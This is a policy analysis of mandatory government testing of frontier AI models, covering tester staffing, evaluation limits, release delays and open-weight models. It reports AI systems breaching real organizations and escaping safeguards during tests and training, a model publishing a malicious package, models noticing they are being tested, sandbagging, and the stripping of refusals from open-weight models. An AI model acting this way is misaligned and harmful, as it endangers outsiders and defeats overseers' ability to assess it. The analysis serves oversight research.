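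The one good reason to give testers a copy of the weights is that the NSA may not be willing to run a classified benchmark on a company's computers, even with the logs switched off. Developers have accepted such transfers voluntarily. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. But OpenAI chose the site and the model, and a developer under a legal duty might have no say in either.

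The objection therefore holds against a general duty to hand over weights, but mostly fails against compulsory testing on the developer's own computers. A statute could require testers to work there by default and allow a copy of the weights only if the agency showed that a particular test required one. The agency would also need to show that its storage was at least as secure as the developer's, and delete the copy when the test ended.

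## Whether there are enough competent testers

Access to a developer's computers is useful only if a government can find enough people who know what to test. If it can't, mandatory testing either delays models while they wait their turn or allows their release after a rushed check.

### Staff and budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million (about $88 million) in yearly funding. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, though HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify the period the money covers. The institute's director, Beaumont (2025), writes in *Our 2025 year in review* that by December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models in about two years.

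CAISI, UK AISI's American counterpart, is far smaller. The Trump administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year and has no permanent director, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The think tank IFP puts its funding at about $15 million, including a loan from a federal technology fund. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that UK AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff, which suggests CAISI has roughly 30 people.

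Figures for the other testers are patchy, and the table marks the gaps as unclear.

| Tester | Staff | Yearly funding | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Roughly 30, inferred from UK AISI's size | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, about 16 a year since 2023 |
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million | More than 30 models, about 15 a year |
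| EU AI Office | 38 recent recruits; number of testers unclear | Unclear | No model evaluation of its own announced |
| METR | Unclear | Unclear; relies on donors | Yearly total unclear; tested internal models from four companies in early 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Unclear | Unclear | A round of tests "every couple of weeks", about 25 a year |
| Scale AI (commercial) | Unclear for this work | Unclear for this work | About 30 models on one chemistry test |

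The NSA would do the testing under Representative Gottheimer's bill, but the size of its workforce is classified.

The outputs in the table come from different kinds of work, so they can't be added together. Apollo Research, which gave its figure in a job advertisement, concentrates on whether models scheme against their developers. Scale's test, built with CAISI, consists of 600 chemistry questions that could serve harmless or harmful purposes, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Once experts have written the questions, running them on another model takes little labour.

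### The arithmetic of a mandate

A simple sum shows whether a group of testers can keep up with a legal requirement:

load = (covered releases per year × team-weeks per model) ÷ team-weeks available per year

As an illustration, suppose a law covers 40 releases a year, each release takes one team four weeks to test, and there are three teams that each work 50 weeks a year. Testing every model would take 160 team-weeks a year, but the teams can supply only 150. If nothing else changes, the backlog grows every year by ten team-weeks, or two and a half models. After four years, ten models are waiting, and a developer that joins the queue waits about 13 weeks for testing to start.

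A load below 1 can still produce long waits, because releases don't arrive at even intervals. With a fourth team the load falls to 0.8, but if releases come at random and tests vary widely in length, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about three weeks before testing begins. A fifth team cuts that to less than a week. To avoid long waits, a testing body needs more staff than its average workload seems to justify, and budget officials may see the staff's spare time as waste.

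Gottheimer's bill would keep the queue from growing forever by letting developers release their models if the agency misses its deadline. But at a load of 1.07, at least two or three models a year would come out without a finished review. Repeat reviews of modified models would add to the load. If half the models in the example had one such update a year, the number of reviews would rise from 40 to 60.

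Nobody can put exact real numbers into the formula, since no American law yet defines the covered models. Scale found about 30 frontier models to test this autumn, including some from earlier years, so 20 to 40 covered releases a year is a reasonable guess. The time per model varies more, from the one week that evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the EU's example of 20 business days and the months that a deeper audit takes. If half of CAISI's 30 or so people test models in teams of five, CAISI has three teams. That gives these loads:

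| Covered releases a year | 1 week each | 4 weeks each | 8 weeks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 1.07 |
| 40 | 0.27 | 1.07 | 2.13 |

On these assumptions, CAISI could briefly test every frontier model, or test 20 models for as long as the EU suggests. It couldn't do 40 four-week reviews, and it would have to stop evaluating Chinese open-weight models to come close. The team size and the share of staff who test are guesses, but CAISI's record of about 16 evaluations a year fits the estimate. On the same assumptions, an institute with UK AISI's staff would have ten teams, and 40 four-week reviews would take up about a third of their time.

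More teams would cost little by the industry's standards. IFP estimates that a technical post at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so a team of five would cost $1.75 million a year. It thinks CAISI needs $26 million a year for a limited version of its present tasks and $84 million for all of them. The White House requested $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year. Representative Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law would provide $20 million a year, although he thinks it needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

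Recruitment is harder to fix. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the same House hearing that people with the right skills can easily earn more in the private sector. UK AISI pays staff below senior level at most £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They often treat the job as a "tour of duty", so the institute has to keep replacing them. CAISI also has to recruit without stable leadership. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, and his successor resigned within months.

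Continuous evaluation would need still more people. METR has six employees working inside Anthropic. If each of the twelve developers with published safety frameworks needed six resident evaluators, the total would be 72, more than twice CAISI's apparent staff. But they could notice problems during training.

### What the tests can measure

Hiring wouldn't solve the problem if the tests stopped giving useful results. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. To find a model's limit, testers need tasks that it often fails, and METR has few that are long enough for the best models.

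The measurements are uncertain even below that ceiling. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at about 4.9 hours, but plausible values ranged from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. If a law set a threshold at eight hours, that measurement couldn't reliably show whether the model was above or below it.

Longer tasks take a long time to build. Timing one person on a 200-hour task would take five working weeks, and testers would want several people to try it. METR has started to try a different approach, simulating work with models that can do 200-hour tasks, according to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

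IFP's $84 million budget is probably too low if other evaluation suites age as fast as METR's. METR introduced the current version of its suite in January 2026 and by May was warning about results above 16 hours. IFP's budget assumes that a suite can run for many years before it needs major updates, which would let CAISI move its engineers to other work.

UK AISI warned in July that cheap tests can understate a model's cyber abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails to break into a network on a small budget may succeed if it can run for longer. IFP budgeted computing at only 8 percent of staff and overhead costs. The weeks of work in the table of loads go into showing that a flaw is absent, since testers who find one can stop early. UK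 AISI's staff needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot this spring, the New York Times reported.

Models that can detect tests cause a different problem. When Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Apollo found that the model's output often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it thought useful evidence would require substantial further experiments, which it had no time to design. Anthropic described this in the model's system card, so readers could see that the test was inconclusive. An agency facing a legal deadline might have to choose between reporting an inconclusive test and issuing a result it didn't trust.

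UK AISI has experimented with ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. These methods are still being researched, so few people could use them if a statute required them today.

Agents are also difficult to test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. In his example of an agent that books a flight, older methods checked only whether the booking was correct, so they could miss a serious mistake along the way. A tester who reads every step will catch more but needs far longer per model. Having other AI systems read the steps would save time, but METR has found them unreliable.

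### Accidents during tests

Several tests in 2026 harmed uninvolved people. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of its own evaluations. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, and Meta has reported a similar accident.

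The Anthropic cases are most relevant to outside testers because one partner built all four evaluations. The partner presumably knew how to write a hard hacking test, but running one safely takes a different skill. A model that is good at hacking uses gaps in the isolation to pursue its goal, and it may treat a real company it reaches as part of the test.

These accidents can also happen while a developer is training its own model. A rogue OpenAI model in training got past its safeguards and hacked an Australian government website to get health statistics, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Britain's October budget included £40 million for a unit to investigate such incidents. Still, a law that required hundreds of hacking tests a year would spread this risk to more organizations, some of them new to the work.

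The incidents suggest three requirements for a standard for testers. Before loading the model, the tester should try to reach the internet from inside the test environment. Someone with the power to stop the run should watch it live. The tester should also be required to warn any outsider whose systems the model touches. California's new registry of auditors under AB 1405 will set standards for independence and integrity, but those qualities would not have closed the gap in Anthropic's evaluations. If these checks added one week per model, the load in the first example would rise from 1.07 to 1.33.

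### Who should do the testing

Gottheimer objects that private testers lack capacity and security clearances. But the government grants clearances, and employees of defence contractors have held them for decades.

His point about capacity applies to the government too. CAISI is small, and its testing seems to have had little influence on the administration's decisions about which models to hold back this year, Transformer reports. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on models released this summer list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. The NSA has far more hackers, but it would have to take them off other work, and their hacking skills don't qualify them to judge how much a model could help someone make a biological virus.

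Supporters of private testing want officials to accredit the testers instead. The Great American AI Act, a House draft, would have CAISI license and oversee independent verification organizations. Accreditation would keep out careless firms, but it wouldn't train new testers, and assessing a testing firm takes the same scarce experts as assessing a model. If CAISI had 30 people and had to license a dozen firms, it would do fewer tests of its own for a year or two. That would be worthwhile if each firm then added at least one team of testers.

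Fees from developers could pay for the growth. The FDA has charged drug companies for reviews since 1992, and an application with clinical data now costs more than $4 million. If developers shared IFP's full $84 million budget across 40 releases, each review would cost them $2.1 million, or about 0.04% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue. But fees can't raise federal salaries to the level AI companies pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre, which an outside organization would run for the government. Such centres can usually pay more than the civil service, and many have cleared staff, so one could answer both of Gottheimer's objections.

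The most optimistic claim is that a mandate would produce more testers, because firms would hire and train them once every large developer had to buy their services. Demand has already had some effect without a law. In January 2026, Apollo Research announced its change to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and cited a "quickly growing market demand" for its work (Apollo Research, 2026). It later announced a Washington office and expected more rounds of hiring (Apollo Research, *Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026).

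A mandate may increase demand for testing faster than it increases the supply of competent testers. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, so a mandate would bring it more requests without more revenue. New firms compete with developers and governments for the same few people, so a mandate could raise salaries before it produces many more testers. A buyer who needs a certificate by a certain date may also accept a cheap set of multiple-choice questions. Demand for certificates would then grow faster than demand for skilled testing, unless accreditation set a minimum depth for the tests.

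Lead time would ease most of the shortage of testers. Illinois won't require its first audits until 2028, so firms have more than a year to hire for them. The EU set its rule without waiting for more evaluators and excused developers that can't find a qualified one, which lets releases go ahead but weakens the incentive to train evaluators. A federal law could start with the few models that clearly exceed their predecessors in a dangerous ability and add others as accredited teams became available. Halving the number of covered releases from 40 to 20 would reduce each team's workload as much as doubling the number of teams, and Congress could do it in the first year.

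## What a testing period costs in time and competitive position

A review takes time even when testers can start immediately. Opponents of a compulsory testing period argue that a developer would lose revenue while it waited, that rivals could overtake it, that China would catch up, and that people who defend computer networks would wait longer for better tools. Sam Altman has called a requirement for government approval disastrous, and Senator Ted Cruz has described AI as a race with China. Some industry officials wanted a 14-day window in Trump's executive order.

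Neither Altman nor Cruz opposes all regulation, so much of the disagreement is about how long a review takes and how much each day of delay matters.

### The delay in index points

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, is set at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A wait of *d* days is therefore equivalent to losing about 14 × *d* / 365 points of normal improvement in the best available model.

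A testing period can also be measured against how long a leading model stays in front. Epoch AI counted 17 models that took first place between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. The table compares the testing windows in American proposals with both measures, and with the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which Epoch AI estimated in May at four months.

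| Window | Where it appears | Index points | Share of a seven-week lead | Share of a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Executive Order 14409 (voluntary maximum); American AI Security Act | 1.2 | 61% | 25% |
| 45 days | Warner's September bill | 1.7 | 92% | 37% |
| 60 days | American AI Security Act with its extension | 2.3 | 122% | 49% |
| 90 days | May draft of the executive order; the 2024 Romney bill | 3.5 | 184% | 74% |

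A loss of 1.2 points is small compared with the margin of error of about three points either way on Claude Fable 5's score, but it is larger than the 0.8-point lead that put the model in first place in June 2026. Epoch AI explains that when the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. On that conversion, a 30-day wait means losing about a quarter of a doubling, and a 90-day wait about 70 percent of one.

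The same testing windows look much worse when compared with the typical lead of seven weeks, which is shorter than a 60-day wait. But Epoch counts any rise in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. Several of the leads would be longer if it counted only statistically significant rises.

Newer data raise these estimates somewhat. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's index, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November. That would put the average rise since September 2024 at about 17 points a year, and the four testing windows would equal 1.4, 2.1, 2.8 and 4.2 points of progress. Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds models, so a comparison across two years is approximate, and the November jump may be a one-off.

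The four-month estimate of the lag is probably too low. Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up once it is not significantly worse than an earlier leader, and a stricter test gives a lag of six months. The gap averaged 8 points, or almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months for cyber abilities. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A 90-day window would take up about 43 percent of a seven-month lag, compared with 74 percent of a four-month lag.

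### What the calculation leaves out

The table counts the whole window as extra time, but developers already spend weeks testing a near-final model, and outside testers can work alongside them. If a developer needed three weeks for its own tests anyway, a 30-day window would add nine days, or about 0.3 points, and a 90-day window would add 69 days, or 2.6 points. This overlap saves no time if the developer changes the model substantially in the last week and the law requires the review to start again.

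A testing period's effect on a company's rank depends on whether its competitors also have to wait. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on Epoch's index on 18 November 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro 23 days later. If Google alone had waited 30 days, its model would have come out on 18 December, a week after OpenAI's, and would never have led. If both companies had waited, Gemini 3 Pro would still have led for 23 days, starting a month later.

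Most of the bills cover only the largest developers, so a smaller American company could still gain on those developers. A foreign company would have to wait before selling its model in the United States but could release it elsewhere first.

A 30-day testing period delays each new model's release by 30 days, but the delays don't add up from one model to the next. The developer's engineers keep working during the review, and they can use the new model themselves.

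That changes if the law covers internal use, as the draft SAFE AI Act would. Engineers would then have to write code and run experiments with the older model until the review ended. If a developer finished three generations of models a year, each helping to build the next, a 30-day wait before internal use could leave its engineers without the better model for up to 90 days a year. Some of that loss would carry over into later models. The warning about lost progress is therefore most plausible for this version of the rule.

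### Whether China would catch up

Judging by Epoch's scores, a long enough testing window might have narrowed the American lead this summer. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. The best American model then was Fable 5 at 162.5, a lead of 5.2 points, ignoring the US government's suspension of Fable 5 in June. A 30-day window would have made no difference on that date, because Fable 5 would have come out on 9 July. With a window of 45 or 60 days, the best American model available would have been GPT-5.5 Pro, with a lead of 4.4 points. With 90 days it would have been GPT-5.4 Pro, with a lead of only 1.2 points, well within the margin of error.

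A testing period of a month or two would have done little harm to the American position against China in July, while three months would have nearly erased the public lead. The example exaggerates the loss because it assumes that no American developer ran its own tests during the review. It also assumes that Moonshot would have released the same model on the same day.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes that second assumption. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies so closely. They train their models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation, and adopt techniques that American companies have already shown to work. If an American model comes out later, they have to wait for it too. ChinaTalk concludes that release delays would probably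 sustain the true gap and might widen it.

The argument can be made more exact. Let *s* be the share of an American release delay that gets passed on to Chinese developers. Then:

gap between released models = old gap − (1 − *s*) × delay

gap between American models inside the labs and Chinese models = old gap + *s* × delay

With an old gap of 6.5 months, a three-month delay and *s* = 0.5, the gap between released models falls to five months, and the gap between the best existing models, released or not, grows to eight. If *s* is 0, Chinese companies lose no time and the public gap falls to 3.5 months. If *s* is 1, the public gap doesn't change.

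The value of *s* is hard to estimate. Distillation requires a model that outsiders can query, but Chinese companies also learn from published research, and spies can steal secrets or weights whether or not a model is on sale, so a value near 1 seems too optimistic. A value of 0 is harder to believe, because it would mean that Chinese companies learn nothing from released models.

The two gaps matter to different people. An American company competing for customers in Brazil or India cares about the models it can sell there, so it can reasonably object if a review reduces that lead. National security depends more on what the American government and its contractors can use, and a review by the National Security Agency would give the government access to the model before anyone else could buy it.

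Lost revenue could still slow American research, because developers spend much of their revenue on chips. ChinaTalk replies that each step in ability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a modest cut in computing power would set a developer back less than one might expect. If a step took three times as much computing power, for example, a developer that lost 10 percent of its computing power would fall behind by about a tenth of a step. ChinaTalk also doubts that the sales American companies lost would necessarily go to Chinese ones. Many customers would presumably spend another month using the American model they already had.

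Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can now do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. A business that has to wait for a better American model has more alternatives than it did a year ago, and they are often Chinese.

### Slower access for defenders

A model that finds software flaws helps whoever gets it first. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Claude Mythos Preview. The evidence that AI caused the increase is mostly its timing, but the link is plausible because Anthropic's partners had been using the model to find and fix flaws.

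If a testing rule kept such a model from defenders for a month, some security flaws would go unfixed for a month longer. Attackers wouldn't necessarily have to wait. Epoch found in October that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

This is a strong objection to a rule that treats every outside user alike, but a law could give hospitals, utilities and software companies early access during the review, just as the partners got Mythos Preview while the public was still waiting. Under Trump's order, defenders would wait too, because its 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners. Early access also risks another leak like the one in April.

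### Delays that developers chose in 2026

Developers held back models several times this year without a law, and some of the delays were as long as those in the bills.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, about two months after announcing Mythos Preview, a model of the same class. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with new safeguards for general release. Towards AI's newsletter on the June suspension, *TAI #209*, relays Anthropic's claim that its own staff, private testers and the American and British governments spent thousands of hours trying to get past these safeguards. Between the announcement and the release, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro took first place on Epoch's index and held it for 47 days. Fable 5 then took the lead when it came out.

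OpenAI's pause in August was shorter but affected its research. The company said on 18 August that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks, according to Axios, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Two weeks of progress amounts to about half a point on the index. But a pause in training can also delay every later model, so it probably set OpenAI back more than a two-week wait before a release would have.

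In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. The delay came from the test results, not from the time the tests took. Losses from holding back a dangerous model shouldn't count against testing, or a test would look more burdensome the more problems it found.

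These cases show that a leading company can survive a delay of two months. They are weaker evidence about compulsory delays, because each company chose a time and length it could manage. Anthropic also earned money and goodwill from the partners who had access, which a developer might not be able to do during a government review.

There is little evidence on lost sales, but Anthropic's revenue offers an indirect clue. On Epoch's scores, no Anthropic model held first place between September 2024, when OpenAI's first reasoning models came out, and June 2026. Cloutier and colleagues still put the company's annual recurring revenue, its current sales projected over a year, at more than $65 billion in August. A company can evidently grow very fast without the top score on a general index, perhaps because customers care more about particular uses such as coding. This doesn't show how much more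 Anthropic would have earned if it had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

### Deadlines with automatic clearance

The usual way to limit delay is to clear a model automatically at a deadline, as in the American AI Security Act. With a fixed date, a developer can hand over a near-final model early, run its own tests during the review and tell customers when to expect the product. An open-ended review of the same average length would be harder to plan around.

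A deadline also changes how reviewers work. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, deadlines for testing AI models could also lead to unsafe approvals, because a model would go on sale if its reviewers missed the deadline.

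Automatic clearance therefore sacrifices the most safety when a review is turning up problems. A tester who finds something worrying on day 25 has five days to confirm it, and the developer has little reason to answer questions quickly. An extension helps, but an understaffed agency may use it for every model. The 30-day review in Gottheimer's bill would then become a 60-day review, and the loss from the delay would rise from 1.2 to 2.3 points.

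Anthropic's draft bill sets no fixed testing period and lets a federal judge decide whether to hold back a release, so most developers would lose no time. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm above the draft's threshold, so a judge would have to act on a prediction of harm. Without a guaranteed period before release, testers might not have enough evidence to bring to court.

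A better compromise would keep the short deadline for most models and allow more time only when the tester reports a specific finding. Suppose every covered model waits 30 days and one in ten waits another 60. The average wait rises from 30 days to 36, which adds about 0.2 points. The harm would fall heavily on the developer that has to wait 90 days, which could lose its place to a rival. But that developer's model would have given testers a reason to worry, and a right to challenge the finding in court would protect the developer from an unjustified extension.

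## Open-weight models

A short review with an extension for worrying findings will still let some dangerous models through. The developer can withdraw such a model later if it runs only on the developer's own computers, but not once the weights are public.

### What publication changes

Officials could order a developer to delete its copy of a model and a hosting site to remove the link, but people who had already downloaded the model would still have it. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act and the California plan would therefore do little about published weights. UK AISI has written of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

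A company that runs its own model can also watch for misuse. In 2026 Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Account bans and filters run on the company's servers, so they don't protect a model that users download. A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but users can remove them by training it further. In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, CAISI (2026) noted that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust those are.

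Other companies also build on published weights. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, based its own coding model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A test of Kimi K2.5 couldn't have covered whatever Anysphere's training added. Later versions can also lose unwanted traits. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a model that the company CTGT trained on a DeepSeek model's answers. The DeepSeek model denied that there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, but CTGT's model did not.

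A testing requirement may be impossible to enforce against a foreign publisher. Americans can use Moonshot's models without buying anything from Moonshot, so a ban on its American sales wouldn't stop them. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee's Republicans and the House select committee on China found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, according to Uren. In August, 60 percent of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure excludes copies running on private computers.

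Releasing a model's weights weakens every version of the testing requirement. Revoking an approval achieves little once the weights are public, yearly audits come after they have spread, and a published test report describes a version that users may already have changed. A requirement to give the government access to the model is weakened least, provided the government finishes its tests before the release.

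### The last chance to test, or a ban

Supporters of compulsory testing argue that a review before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. If testers miss a dangerous ability in a closed model, the developer can add a filter later. With an open model, the review is the last chance to prevent the harm. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had already used DeepSeek's model to attack organizations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

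Opponents of mandatory testing argue that developers cannot guarantee how other people will use an open-weight model, so requiring them to prove it safe amounts to banning its release.

Whether a testing law would ban open-weight models depends on what the developer has to prove. A duty to prove that a published model is harmless would be a ban. A law could instead require a test of whether a capable attacker with a stated budget could push the model past a stated danger threshold. Weaker models would pass. Better refusals would not help a model that failed, because the attacker would remove them, so opponents are right that the rule would permanently block the release of the most dangerous open models. The remaining disagreement is over whether anyone should publish such models, and lawmakers can't write a testing law without taking a side on that.

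### Testing after hostile modification

Developers have usually reported how often the published version of an open model refuses harmful requests, but an attacker may use a modified version. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to simulate such an attacker by training the model to stop refusing and then to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

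OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, and its refusals fell to almost zero with no loss of general ability. In biology, the modified model scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's internal tests, and it fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In hacking, the extra training made little difference, partly because the original model had not been refusing those tasks. No version could complete a simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company had rated o3 below its "High" danger level, and that its internal safety group concluded the modified gpt-oss didn't reach that level either.

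Wallace and colleagues also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. On most biology tests, some existing open model scored at or near its level. They had modified only gpt-oss, so the comparison probably overstated what it added. But they may have underestimated its absolute ability, because they had little specialist training data and used simple tools.

A rule based only on added risk would let total risk build up through small increases. Suppose five developers in turn publish models, each scoring four points higher on a biology test than the best open model before it. Each developer can truthfully say that it added little, but together they have raised the top score among models anyone can download by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this pattern and recommend weighing absolute risk as well. A law would need a fixed limit on risk alongside any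 comparison with rival models.

Outside groups had a limited role in the study. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, worked with OpenAI on four more biology tests. The modified model did about as well as o3 on these and roughly 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek model with web access. METR (2025) reviewed the method but ran no tests of its own. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

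METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR's own table adds up to eight. METR considers that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. In one of these, METR asked for clear criteria for the "High" rating, and OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally in advance but did not share them. METR could therefore judge how hard OpenAI had pushed the model but not how close the model had come to the threshold. A legally required test would need a threshold that the tester can see.

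METR was not asked what would happen if, for example, a biology company with more money retrained the model for its own purposes and published the result. Testers have to assume some budget for the attacker, and someone can always spend more. Even a modest budget is expensive to simulate. If CAISI spent $1 million on computing for each of ten models, it would use up its entire yearly appropriation of $10 million.

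Newer work suggests that the attacker's job has become easier. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic weakened the refusals of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and found that the model could still do most of its normal tasks. In a test of attacks on the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if people worry about open ones. But the security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and refused none of its hacking tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, so attackers would hardly need to modify it.

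### From preview to download

Developers often offer an open model through their own interface before they publish the weights. Testing could take place in that interval without any change to their release plans. The French developer Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026. It planned to let cybersecurity experts and government authorities test a less restricted version before it published the weights on 27 October, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*. The weights came out on 29 October, according to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

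| Model | First announced or available | Weights public | Interval | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 16 June | None | CAISI finished 22 days after release |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | Due by 27 July | 11 days | UK AISI and CAISI published results on 23 July |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | About two weeks later | About 14 days | Security partners that Z.ai had vetted |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October | 29 October | 23 days | Experts and government authorities, before the weights came out |

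A compulsory 30-day review would have added a week to Mistral's interval and 19 days to Moonshot's. That is a short delay for the only test that can still change the outcome, although none of these developers had said that a bad result would stop the release.

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3 by two weeks. The company said the model was so good at exploiting security flaws that it needed time to strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic still got past the released model's safeguards with fairly simple techniques. But Z.ai also used the delay to warn organizations about weaknesses in their systems, Ding and Anderson report. Such warnings remain useful after release, because a flaw that has been fixed stays fixed even if an attacker removes the model's refusals.

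Mistral says its model refuses 96.6 percent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate measured among open models. That figure describes the model as published. The test of the less restricted version would be more informative, but the only performance figures News.at found came from Mistral.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and it has mostly done so after release. Its first evaluation, in autumn 2025, covered three DeepSeek models, the oldest of which had been available since January. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure of them complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4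 and GLM-5.2, also after they were available to download.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before the model's weights were due to be released. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The testers ran only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.

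If a foreign model has a public preview, a government can test it before its weights are released, even without legal power over the publisher. The results can warn defenders and help businesses choose a model, but they don't prevent the release. In August the White House told American companies that Chinese open-weight models would not be tested under its voluntary framework, according to The Standard's *White House spares Chinese-developed open-weight AI models from govt safety testing*.

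### How laws and bills treat open weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, advised the US government not to restrict open weights yet. It found too little evidence that they added enough risk, beyond that of closed models and existing technology, to justify restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds and prepare to act if a model crossed one. Two years later the evidence of hacking risk is much stronger, but the government still has no power to act on it.

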